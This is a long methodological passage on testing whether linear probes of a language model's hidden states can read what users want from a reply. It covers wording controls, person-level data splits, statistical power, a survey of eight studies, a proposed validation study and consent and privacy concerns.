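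Any edit alters the hidden state, so some change in the probe's reading is inevitable, and the test also needs trivial edits as a baseline. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a language model reword 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum on bad behaviour without changing the conflict. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed the verdicts of four other models 7.5 per cent of the time. That is roughly how often the models' verdicts changed when they judged the same unedited post again (4 to 13 per cent). Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. More than a third of the dilemmas kept their verdicts after trivial edits but not after the change in point of view, so a probe's stability under trivial edits is only weak evidence that it doesn't read wording.

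Two reviewers checked 100 of the reworded posts and agreed that all of them kept the conflict. Keeping the author's desire the same is harder. One edit added that everyone the narrator had talked to thought they did the right thing. This leaves the conflict unchanged, but a person who writes it may well be hoping for agreement. Only the post's author can say whether the reworded version still fits what they want.

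If the probe's output changes with the wording, the model's belief may have changed too. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared pairs of conversations on the same topics, where one conversation in each pair hinted at the user's race, gender or age. They measured the distance between the hidden states and how much the model's film recommendations changed. The two correlated strongly in some cases (up to 0.87) but only weakly where the recommendations hardly changed. A validator can make the same comparison with replies to the wedding message. If the probe moves from "verdict" to "comfort" but the revealed belief and the reply stay the same, the probe is probably reading the wording.

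### The same wording from people with different wants

The researcher gives people with a real family quarrel a list of opening messages and asks them to send the one that suits them. Afterwards, each person privately reports what they wanted. From those who sent "Am I wrong for skipping my sister's wedding?", the researcher selects 50 who wanted comfort and 50 who wanted a verdict.

The model receives the same text 100 times, so once the researcher has balanced the groups, every probe must be right about exactly 50 people. A score of 60 would mean the researcher made a mistake, such as forgetting to remove a saved note about the user. Before balancing, the share of people with the more common desire is also the input ceiling for that message.

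To test the probe, the researcher has to add a clue to what each person wants. Each person can write one earlier turn in their own words, while the final question stays fixed. One might write "My friends all say I did nothing wrong", and another "My friends all say I was selfish". The researcher then pairs people who want different things but whose earlier turns have similar ratings for tone, politeness and length. On these pairs, a framing probe should still be right about half the time. A desire probe should do better, though perhaps not by much, because it is hard to tell from either of those sentences what the person wants. Replacing each earlier turn with a randomly chosen person's should bring accuracy back to 50 per cent, as in the swapped-history control for choices.

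How people interpret a question depends on whom they are asking as well as its wording. Crowdworkers in a study by Cheng and colleagues interpreted identical questions differently when they imagined asking an AI, so all participants should know who will answer.

### A want reported of someone else

A person might write, "My mother skipped her sister's wedding and wants someone to tell her she did nothing wrong. Was she wrong?" This message contains the vocabulary of reassurance, but the mother is the one who wants reassurance. The writer may want a frank verdict to help them decide whether to persuade her to apologise.

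To build a test from such messages, the researcher recruits people with a relative in a dispute and privately asks each person what the relative wants to hear and what they themselves want from the reply. The researcher keeps only people whose two answers differ, including some who want a verdict while their relative wants comfort and some with the reverse. Each person then writes a message that mentions what the relative wants.

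A probe that reads wording instead of desire should output the relative's desire almost every time, so its accuracy for the writer's desire would be close to zero. This design is unusually sensitive because the fault shows up as below-chance accuracy. A probe that averages hidden states over the whole message is probably more prone to this fault than one that reads the last position, since the average includes the words about the relative.

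Models seem fairly good at telling people apart. When *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) gave models the profiles of two people and asked about one, the models rarely confused them. If this also holds for wants, the revealed belief will usually be right about who wants what, and an output of "comfort" for the message above would be the probe's mistake. The study did not test wants, though, so the researcher still has to check the revealed belief for each message.

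The private question about the writer is essential. Some people who write about their mother want a kind paragraph to forward to her, so they want comfort from the reply. Others are asking about themselves and have invented the mother.

### A paraphrase that removes style

In the last design, the researcher has an editor or a language model rewrite labeled messages in one plain style. The rewriter removes apologies, exclamation marks, slang and dialect, but keeps the facts, the request and any statement of what the person wants. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes an automated system of this kind, which looks for hints about a user's identity and removes those that don't matter to the question.

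Each writer should confirm that the paraphrase of their text still says what they meant. A classifier should also be unable to recover the original tone or dialect from the paraphrase, since otherwise some of the style has survived. The researcher then runs the probe on the paraphrases without retraining it.

A drop in accuracy could mean that the probe relied on style. It could also mean that the rewritten text is unlike anything in the probe's training data. A second set of paraphrases, which change as many words but keep each writer's tone, can test for this. If accuracy falls equally on both sets, the rewriting itself caused the drop.

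A probe may also do worse on the paraphrases because tone can be real evidence. Some people show that they want comfort only by how they write, and removing the tone removes that clue. This lowers the input ceiling for every method, including a perfect probe, so the researcher should estimate the ceiling again on the paraphrases. If the best available method drops from 76 to 70 per cent and the probe from 72 to 67, the lost evidence roughly accounts for the probe's drop. A drop to 55 would mean that the probe relied on style much more than the evidence justified.

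Paraphrasing can make the probe more accurate for some people and less accurate for others, which an average would hide. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, so models have been trained on few examples of how its speakers ask for things. A researcher should compare results before and after the paraphrase separately for people who write in a dialect. If the probe becomes more accurate for them once the dialect is removed, the dialect had been distorting its reading of what they wanted.

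## Testing the probe on people it has not seen

A desire probe is useful only for people whose desires the researcher has not already recorded. Its score on the people in its training data is almost no evidence of how well it works on anyone else, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels even if they are random.

### Why a linear probe can fit random labels

Suppose a researcher collects one message from each of 300 people, saves a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each message, and then replaces every label with the result of a coin toss. A linear probe trained on this data can still get all 300 labels right.

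The reason is easier to see in two dimensions. If three dots on a page are not in a row and each is red or blue, a straight line can separate the colours in all eight possible colourings. With four dots at the corners of a square, a line can separate the colours in 14 of the 16 colourings, and fails only when opposite corners match and neighbours differ. With each added dimension, a flat boundary can handle one more dot, however the dots are coloured. In 4,096 dimensions, the probe has 4,096 weights to adjust and only 300 equations of the form v·h = y to satisfy, so it can fit any labels if the hidden states are linearly independent.

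Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that a linear probe without the constant b can separate

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

of the 2^p ways to divide p points in N dimensions into two classes. If p is no larger than N, this equals 2^p, so the probe can fit every possible labelling. At p = 2N it can fit exactly half of them. A probe with 4,096 weights therefore has an even chance of perfectly fitting random labels on 8,192 messages. The theorem assumes that no N or fewer of the points are linearly dependent. Two people who send identical messages break this assumption.

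In an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover also asked what a perfect fit implies about a new point. With 300 people in 4,096 dimensions, it implies nothing, because one probe that fits the training data perfectly will classify the next person as wanting comfort, and another will classify them as wanting a verdict. Cover left out two things that help in practice. Points of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the classes. The penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Only a test on new people can show whether these effects are enough.

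### Eight messages from one person

Eight messages from each of 300 people make 2,400 rows of data. But if the label is a lasting taste, such as a liking for frankness, all eight of a person's rows have the same label, so the dataset still records the tastes of only 300 people.

Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of rows per person and ρ is the correlation between two rows from the same person. It is the factor by which the repetition inflates the variance of an average. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the number of independent rows that would be equally informative:

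| ρ | Design effect with 8 messages each | What 2,400 rows are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | about 1,410 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | about 530 |
| 1 | 8 | 300 |

The labels of a fixed desire have a ρ of 1. The uncertainty in a test score, however, depends on whether the probe's successes cluster by person. The ρ for these successes can be lower, because a probe may misread someone's first message and get the second right.

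### How a random split rewards recognising the author

If the researcher trains the probe on a random four fifths of the 2,400 rows, the person who wrote a typical test message also wrote five or six of the training messages. The probe can then learn that the person who never uses capitals and signs off with "cheers" wants a verdict. It will be right about that person's remaining messages without having learned anything about how other people show what they want.

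*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an invented test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier trained on three of these people and tested on the fourth is right about half the time. If the researcher takes ten measurements of each person and splits them at random, the classifier is always right, because each person walks at a different speed and that speed is already in the training data with the correct diagnosis.

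They found the same effect in smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, walking and so on. With a random split, the classifier's error was about 2 per cent, even with data from only two people. When they kept each person's recordings on one side of the split, the error was 27 per cent with two people and fell to between 7 and 9 per cent with all 30. Everyone did all six activities, so the label was not a fixed fact about the person, but the random split still understated the error on new people. A probe for a desire that changes from message to message therefore also needs to be tested on people left out of its training data.

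In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how much a classifier relies on recognising people. They took voice recordings from 22 men, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, and shuffled the diagnoses between the men, keeping the same diagnosis for all of each man's recordings. This broke any link between voice and disease. When they split the recordings at random into training and test sets, the classifier's AUC on the shuffled diagnoses still averaged about 0.95. Its AUC on the real diagnoses was no higher, so it had mostly learned to recognise voices. The problem shrank as they added people, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

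Hidden states seem vulnerable too. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model answered a question about a scientist correctly. A hidden-state probe had an AUC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all questions about a scientist were kept on the same side of the split. The two evaluations differed in another way, so the split may not explain the whole gap. The questions were also about the scientists rather than written by them.

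A person-level split prevents this by assigning people, rather than messages, to training or test. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) divided PRISM this way to train reward models, which score replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Asano and colleagues also held out participants when training Cross-Centaur, but did not report whether they did so for their probes.

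Some researchers defend random splits because, with few participants, a person-level split may leave nobody in the training data who resembles the test person, making a good method look bad. Chaibub Neto and colleagues agree that this happens but say the remedy is to recruit more people. They also found that this problem could not by itself explain the gap in results between the two kinds of split in their data.

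M. A. Little raises a more serious objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, which is that a person-level split doesn't remove every confound. Verhoeven and colleagues found an example in a second dataset, Community Alignment. Their reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. These people wrote about similar topics to everyone else, in equally good English, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. To find out whether a desire probe depends on how people were recruited, a researcher has to hold out a whole wave.

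Separating training and test personas is harder still when they are synthetic, because one language model may have invented all of them. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) describes 119 personas written by Claude. Four in the training set and four in the test set collected jazz records. One persona in each set owned an original 1959 Blue Note pressing of John Coltrane's *Giant Steps*, though Atlantic first released the album. A probe could do well on test personas like these because they are partly copies of the training personas.

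The same person can legitimately appear in both the training and test data in one case, when a chatbot is meant to learn a returning user's tastes. Saeb and colleagues would then advise training on that person's earlier messages and testing on later ones. The resulting score applies only to users whose earlier messages were in the training data.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose a probe is right about 61 of 100 held-out people, with one message from each. The standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) = 0.049, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 51 to 71 per cent. If the text-only floor is 55 per cent, this result is too imprecise to show that the probe beats it. With 300 people, the interval would be ±5.5 points. A researcher who has only 300 people can get close to that precision by splitting them into five groups and testing each group in turn on a probe trained on the other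 four.

Comparing the probe with the floor on the same people is more efficient than comparing two separate percentages. People about whom both methods are right, or both wrong, don't favour either method. Let D be the share of people about whom exactly one method is right, and g the probe's true gain in accuracy. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of test people has to be about

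n = 7.85 × (D − g²) / g²

| True gain over the floor | People needed if D = 15% | People needed if D = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 110 | 230 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |

Detecting half the gain takes roughly four times as many people. Extra messages from each person help a little. If each person supplies eight messages and ρ for this comparison is 0.5, one person counts as 8 / 4.5 ≈ 1.8 people who supply one message each, and the number of people needed falls from 930 to about 520.

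When people supply different numbers of messages, it is easier to resample. The researcher draws people from the test set at random, with replacement, and calculates the gain on all their messages. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the gains. Resampling messages instead of people would make the interval too narrow.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

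Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags from ELMo's hidden states. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

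| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and memorised far more. Dropout, a popular method of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Larger penalties on the weights could help too.

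The equivalent for desires is to give each person one random want for all of their messages, which is the shuffle that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used. With a random split, the score then shows how well the probe recognises authors. With a person-level split, a score clearly above chance is a sign of leakage, as it is with synthetic personas. The leakage may come from participants who signed up twice.

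The shuffle also provides a significance test. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with 1,000 different shuffles and counts how often the probe scores at least as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones. Chaibub Neto and colleagues' version assumes one label per person. If everyone wrote eight messages and desires vary between messages, the researcher could instead exchange whole sets of eight labels between people.

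Selectivity is harder to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues object that the random tags don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Some hidden states may make authors easy to recognise, and every probe of those states will then have low selectivity. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes that use the same hidden states.

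### Choosing the layer without looking at the test set

A researcher who tries 32 layers, three token positions and five penalty strengths has 480 versions of the probe. If all of them were useless, each would score 50 per cent on average on 100 test people, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 independent useless probes would score about 59 per cent, and the best of 480 about 65. Real versions resemble one another, so their best score would be inflated less, but choosing the best layer on the test set could easily produce a score of 61 per cent. Chen and colleagues chose layers this way for the accuracies they reported for their demographic probes, though their test set was much larger.

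The remedy is to set the test people aside before doing anything else. The researcher then compares all the versions of the probe on the remaining people, training on four fifths of them, testing on the other fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been tested on. The researcher then runs the version with the best average once on the test people. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of cross-validation to choose its layer. If there are too few people to set any aside permanently, the researcher can rotate the test group as well and choose the settings again each time.

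Every step that is fitted to the data belongs inside this procedure. Tong and colleagues, for example, rescaled and compressed their hidden states using only the training portion. The text-only floor should be fitted and tuned the same way, since a carefully tuned probe will tend to beat an untuned word-count classifier.

### New topics, formats, populations and dates

A person-level split usually leaves everything else the same. The new people answered the same advertisement, wrote about the same subjects and used the same interface. The following tests remove these similarities, roughly in order of difficulty, and each should use new people as well:

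| Test | Example | What a large drop suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New people | other participants in the same study | the probe recognised authors |
| New topics | train on family quarrels, test on work | it learned which subjects go with which desire |
| New elicitation format | a longer conversation, or no appended sentence about the user | it relied on the set-up |
| New population | another country or recruitment source | it learned how one group expresses its wants |
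| Later date | messages from six months later, with a newer model | people's habits or the hidden states have changed |

The best recent evidence on such drops comes from probes of other things. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They kept the amount of training data constant and made it less and less like the test data. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 is the best possible ranking of the answers and 0 is chance:

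| Training data | Middle layer, short answers | Final layer, short answers | Middle layer, long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| a range of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| one other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| one dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

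On short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57. This measure needs no training, so its score was the same in every row. It beat both probes whenever they were tested on unfamiliar data. How far the probes' scores drop depends partly on how one measures correctness. When a language model judged correctness, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55 on short answers.

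The choice of layer mattered much more on unfamiliar data. The final-layer probe trailed by 0.09 on its own dataset but by 0.14 to 0.49 on other datasets. A researcher who wants a desire probe to work on new topics should therefore choose the layer by testing on people who wrote about topics absent from the training data.

Two datasets can also use the same label for different things. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) trained probes for sycophancy on five datasets. The datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Probes that read only three directions, derived from role-played flatterers and critics, transferred better for most pairs of datasets. Some of them did worse on the dataset they were trained on. "Wants comfort" could mean one thing in messages about grief and another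 in messages about a bad exam.

More varied training data can help a probe generalise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that early probes for truth failed on negated statements. But Garg notes that published probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities were 96 to 99 per cent accurate on negated statements about translations. A text classifier trained on the same data was right half the time.

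Changes of format can reduce accuracy just as much. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and on conversations of several turns. Holmov and colleagues' probes, trained on explicit statements about the user, also barely beat guessing on natural conversations. A researcher who appends a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" should also test the probe with other wordings. If accuracy falls sharply, the probe depended on that particular prompt.

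The closest evidence on new populations comes from probes of how well people write in a foreign language, which is at least a property of the author. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used nine collections of learners' texts in seven languages. Their probes' agreement with the official proficiency levels averaged 0.587 on held-out texts from familiar collections and 0.379 on a collection absent from training (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A baseline that used only text, sentence and word length also did worse on the unfamiliar collection, but the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. An unfamiliar collection brought new writers, tasks and graders, and often a new language, so the results don't show which of these caused the drop. A researcher testing a desire probe should change only one of these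 at a time where possible.

Replacing a model does not always harm a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original set of prompts, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set never used for training. On the original set, the probes also beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. Testing a desire probe at a later date also requires new messages and new labels, because people may write differently to chatbots as they get used to them.

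When a score drops, the researcher can collect labels from the new group and train a second probe on them. If the second probe does well, the hidden states still contain the information, but the first probe's direction doesn't fit the new group. Stacey and colleagues found this pattern. Their linear probes still worked when trained and tested on each dataset separately. If the second probe also does badly with as many labels as the first one had, the new messages may reveal less about what their writers want.

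## How far published studies meet these standards

A probe can pass every test on new people and still predict the wrong thing, such as their age instead of what they want. These nine questions cover the whole procedure, and a validated desire probe needs a yes to each:

1. Does the probe predict what people want, as opposed to who they are or how they usually behave?
2. Did real people write the messages?
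3. Does each label come from the person who wrote the message?
4. Does the probe read a language model's hidden states?
5. Did the researchers test the probe on people absent from its training data?
6. Do they report a text-only floor?
7. Do they report a reliability limit, or at least how often people repeat their answers?
8. Do they change the wording while the target stays the same, or the target while the wording stays the same?
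9. Does the result hold in a second group of real people?

The table lists the answers to the questions, in the same order, for eight studies. "Partly" means a study meets the standard for only some of its data or targets. "Not reported" means the study's main text doesn't give this information, and a dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Study | Desire | Real people | Own label | Hidden states | New people | Text-only floor | Reliability | Wording | Second group |
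| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | no | partly | partly | yes | yes | not reported | not reported | no | partly |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | no | no | no | yes | – | not reported | – | yes | no |
| Choi and colleagues | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | not reported | not reported | partly | no |
| Holmov and colleagues | partly | partly | no | yes | not reported | not reported | partly | partly | no |
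| Cheng and colleagues | yes | partly | no | yes | not reported | not reported | not reported | partly | partly |
| Asano and colleagues | partly | yes | yes | yes | not reported | not reported | not reported | no | no |
| Kirin | partly | yes | partly | yes | no | partly | not reported | no | no |
| Jin and colleagues | partly | yes | yes | no | – | – | not reported | – | no |

No study has more than three clear yeses.

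### Common and rare standards

Seven of the eight studies read hidden states, and seven use at least some messages from real people. Both standards are fairly easy to meet, since anyone can download a model and a collection of real chats. Far fewer studies meet the standards that require more work with participants.

None of the eight studies reports how often people give the same label when asked again. Holmov and colleagues came closest by asking models the same question about a user in several wordings. On average, 72 to 78 per cent of a model's answers matched its most common answer. So even a model's belief about a user has limited reliability, but this figure doesn't measure the user's own consistency.

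None of the seven probing studies reports a classifier trained on the full wording. Kirin comes closest, with a baseline that uses the length of the replies and the size of their hidden states but none of their words. This baseline picked the preferred reply 52.9 per cent of the time.

The other baselines are often too easy to beat. Chen and colleagues compared their probes with asking the chatbot about the user, but the chatbot declined to guess the user's gender in 88 per cent of conversations. Choi and colleagues report that their decoder for Llama-3.1-70B matched people's stated gender 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 and 6 per cent for two ways of asking the model. However, always guessing the more common gender would probably have been right about half the time.

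Chen and colleagues report no floor. Instead, they take their probes' higher accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But deeper layers may just put the same verbal clues into a form that a linear probe can use, and Garg later found that word counts did about as well as the probes.

Chen and colleagues also ran the largest test on real people in these studies, using 3,044 Reddit users whose gender earlier researchers had recorded from the tags users attach to their names. They gave Llama-2-Chat five comments by each user and applied the probes they had trained on invented users. The reading probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for men and for women, so a constant guess scores 0.50.

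This result is good evidence that a probe trained on synthetic personas can work on real people, at least for gender. It also supports choosing between probes by testing them on people, because these two differed by only three points on synthetic conversations. But no word-count classifier was tested on the same comments, so nobody knows how much of the 0.85 comes from phrases like "my wife".

### Standards that no study meets together

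No test combines labels from people with controlled wording. Asano and colleagues, Kirin, and Jin and colleagues use labels from people but don't vary the wording. The studies that vary the wording use invented users or take their labels from a model.

Cheng and colleagues took 300 prompts and added an instruction to assume that the user was, or was not, seeking emotional support. They did the same for the other assumptions they studied. All but two of the probes gave significantly higher scores when the instruction encouraged the assumption. Both versions name the assumption, so the probes were not just detecting its name. But the instruction gives the answer outright, which real messages often don't.

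There is a practical reason for this gap, since only a real sender can confirm that a reworded message still fits what they wanted.

No study in the table trains a probe on hidden states to predict a desire that the sender reported. Cheng and colleagues' probes predict desires, but models supplied the labels. Jin and colleagues have senders' private notes but don't probe a chatbot's hidden states. Asano and colleagues have hidden states and people's own choices, but their labels describe tendencies such as risk-taking.

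The combination doesn't seem technically difficult. Soni and colleagues, whose work on essays is not in the table, used hidden states to predict how people said they felt, and tested the predictions on new people. A researcher could do the same with a question about what people wanted. The main obstacle is probably the cost of asking them.

Many of the noes reflect a study's aims rather than a fault in it. Chen et al. built their dashboard to learn how users would react to it, and wrote that they did not expect to find a perfectly reliable internal model. Choi et al. and Holmov et al. set out to read the model's belief, so the person's own label would be the wrong target. Neplenbroek et al. needed invented users to isolate the effect of stereotypes. A "no" under desire is a problem only when someone cites the study as evidence that chatbots know what their users want.

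The lack of a text-only baseline also weakens a study of the model's belief, because the probe can detect wording instead of the belief.

Researchers could fill several gaps without recruiting anyone:

- For the Reddit test, they could train a word-count classifier on Chen and colleagues' synthetic conversations and apply it to the same comments.
- PRISM identifies which conversations belong to the same participant, so Choi and colleagues could repeat their comparison with a person-level split for the linear probes, which they split by example.
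- Asano and colleagues released the choices of 591 people. Anyone could calculate risk scores separately from the odd- and even-numbered gambles and correlate the two, which would give an estimate of reliability.
- Cheng and colleagues' trivia questions come in four versions, such as one where the user suggests a wrong answer. Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split would rule out one kind of leakage. It is probably not the main reason for their scores, because probes trained only on requests for personal advice did just slightly worse on the other datasets.

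### A study that would meet all nine

The target could be whether someone wants support or a frank opinion when they write to a chatbot about a real dispute or decision of their own. Both are common, and confusing them leads to the kind of flattery Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce.

The researcher could start with *ThoughtTrace*. Two coders would read the notes without the messages and record which wants people mention, so that the new study's answer options resemble what people say in their own words. Notes that clearly mention support or frankness would provide the first labels. There may be only a few hundred, but that should be enough to choose a layer, a token position and a penalty before paying new participants.

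The main study needs two groups of 1,500 people. The first could come from an online research panel, and the second from another country or from the users of an existing advice service. Suppose the probe is truly 5 points more accurate than word counts, and that for 30 per cent of people, one method is right and the other is wrong. The study would then have a 94 per cent chance of detecting the gain in each group and an 89 per cent chance of detecting it in both. With 1,000 people per group, the chance of detecting it in both would be 68 per cent.

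A study with 3,000 sessions would be large but feasible. PRISM had 1,500 participants, and Asano and colleagues paid a base rate of £5 for a session with a median length of 36 minutes. At that rate, 3,000 sessions would cost £15,000 before bonuses and fees.

Each session would go as follows:

1. The participant writes an opening message in their own words, without knowing that the researcher will ask what they wanted.
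2. Before any reply appears, they answer a private question: "Some people who send a message like this want support, and others want a frank opinion. Which did you mainly want?" After a short unrelated task, they answer a reworded version.
3. They choose between "some support" and "a frank opinion", shown in random order, and receive only the reply they chose.
4. In each group, 400 randomly selected participants write two more versions of their message in different styles, and confirm that both still fit what they wanted.

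The first private answer is the label, and the researcher estimates the reliability limit from how well it agrees with the second private answer. The choice is another label, obtained by a different method. For half of the participants, step 3 could come before step 2, to check whether the answer influences the choice.

The researcher should first run a pilot with 100 people. If 90 of them want a frank opinion, the researcher needs a different topic, because always guessing "frank" would be right 90 per cent of the time.

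For every opening message, the researcher saves the hidden state at the last token. The researcher should check that the software keeps the end of long inputs. In an earlier version of Kirin's study, it cut off the end of each long conversation, where the replies were. As a result, 615 of the 8,000 test pairs had two identical members, and the scoring rule counted each of these pairs as an error.

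In the first group, the researcher tests the probe by cross-validation with a person-level split. A probe trained on the whole first group then makes predictions for the second group without any retraining. These methods provide the comparison, and any that need training use the same people as the probe:

- always giving the more common answer
- a classifier that sees only the message's framing
- a word-count classifier
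- the model's revealed belief about what the person wants
- a large language model fine-tuned on the full messages, to estimate the input ceiling

The researcher should publish the criteria for failure before collecting any data. Any of these results would count:

| Result | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| In the first group, the 95 per cent interval for the probe's lead over word counts includes zero | the study has not shown that the probe reads more than the words |
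| The lead appears in the first group but not in the second | the probe may work only for people like those in its training data |
| When the probe and the model's revealed belief disagree, the probe is right no more than half the time | the probe is no better a guide to the person than the model's belief is |
| Rewording a message changes the probe's log-odds more than the average gap between people with different wants | the probe mostly reads wording |

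The third criterion works because there are only two possible answers, so whenever the probe and the belief differ, exactly one is right. If they differ for 200 people, the 95 per cent interval for the probe's share of correct answers is about ±7 points.

If even the fine-tuned model barely beats word counts, the study is inconclusive rather than a failure. The researcher would have to repeat it with messages that reveal people's wants less openly.

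### Consent and privacy

Anyone running a validated desire probe would learn things that the user chose not to say or did not notice revealing. Better validation increases this privacy risk, because a company has little reason to act on a guess that someone is desperate for reassurance but could use a reliable reading to sell them things.

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study already had such worries about inferences much less personal than desires. Five of the 19 were uncomfortable that the chatbot was inferring their age, gender and so on. Seven were concerned about privacy, and three of these mentioned targeted advertising. But some were glad that the dashboard showed what the chatbot had inferred. One said of the chatbot's model of its user, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

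Choi and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. By that rule, a chatbot could use a desire probe's reading to offer someone a choice between a gentle and a frank reply, but not to set a price. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could misuse their method to profile users, and say that nobody should use its readings to make decisions about individuals.

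Participants may write differently if they know that the researcher will collect labels by asking whether they wanted support, but they can't give fully informed consent without knowing this. Researchers usually compromise by asking for consent twice. Before the session, they explain that the study is about what messages reveal about the people who write them and that it includes private questions. Afterwards, they explain that the answers will train a classifier to infer unstated wants, and let participants withdraw their data without losing payment.

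The researcher should also report how many people withdraw. Those who withdraw may be the people with the most private wants, and their absence would make the probe look better or worse than it would if everyone had stayed.

Researchers should ask separately for permission to use data and permission to publish it. Asano and colleagues let participants opt out of the public dataset, and 10 of the 601 did, but the reported experiments still used the choices of all 601. A person who wrote about their marriage might object to both uses. If someone withdraws before publication, the researcher can delete their messages and quickly retrain a linear probe, but after publication other people will have copies of the data.

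A researcher who wants to train a desire probe on *ThoughtTrace* should ask an ethics board whether the original consent covers this. Jin and colleagues obtained informed consent, promised anonymity, and had an ethics board's approval. But participants wrote their notes knowing that the chatbot would not see them, and the probe would be trained to recover some of what they wrote.

Messages about disputes also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as a sister whose wedding the writer skipped. Removing names may not be enough, because a relative could recognise the story. It is safer to keep the messages private and share them only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

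The same restriction has to apply to the hidden states, because Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm can recover the exact text of a prompt from them. A researcher who published the hidden states in place of the messages, thinking that lists of numbers are anonymous, could in effect be publishing the messages.
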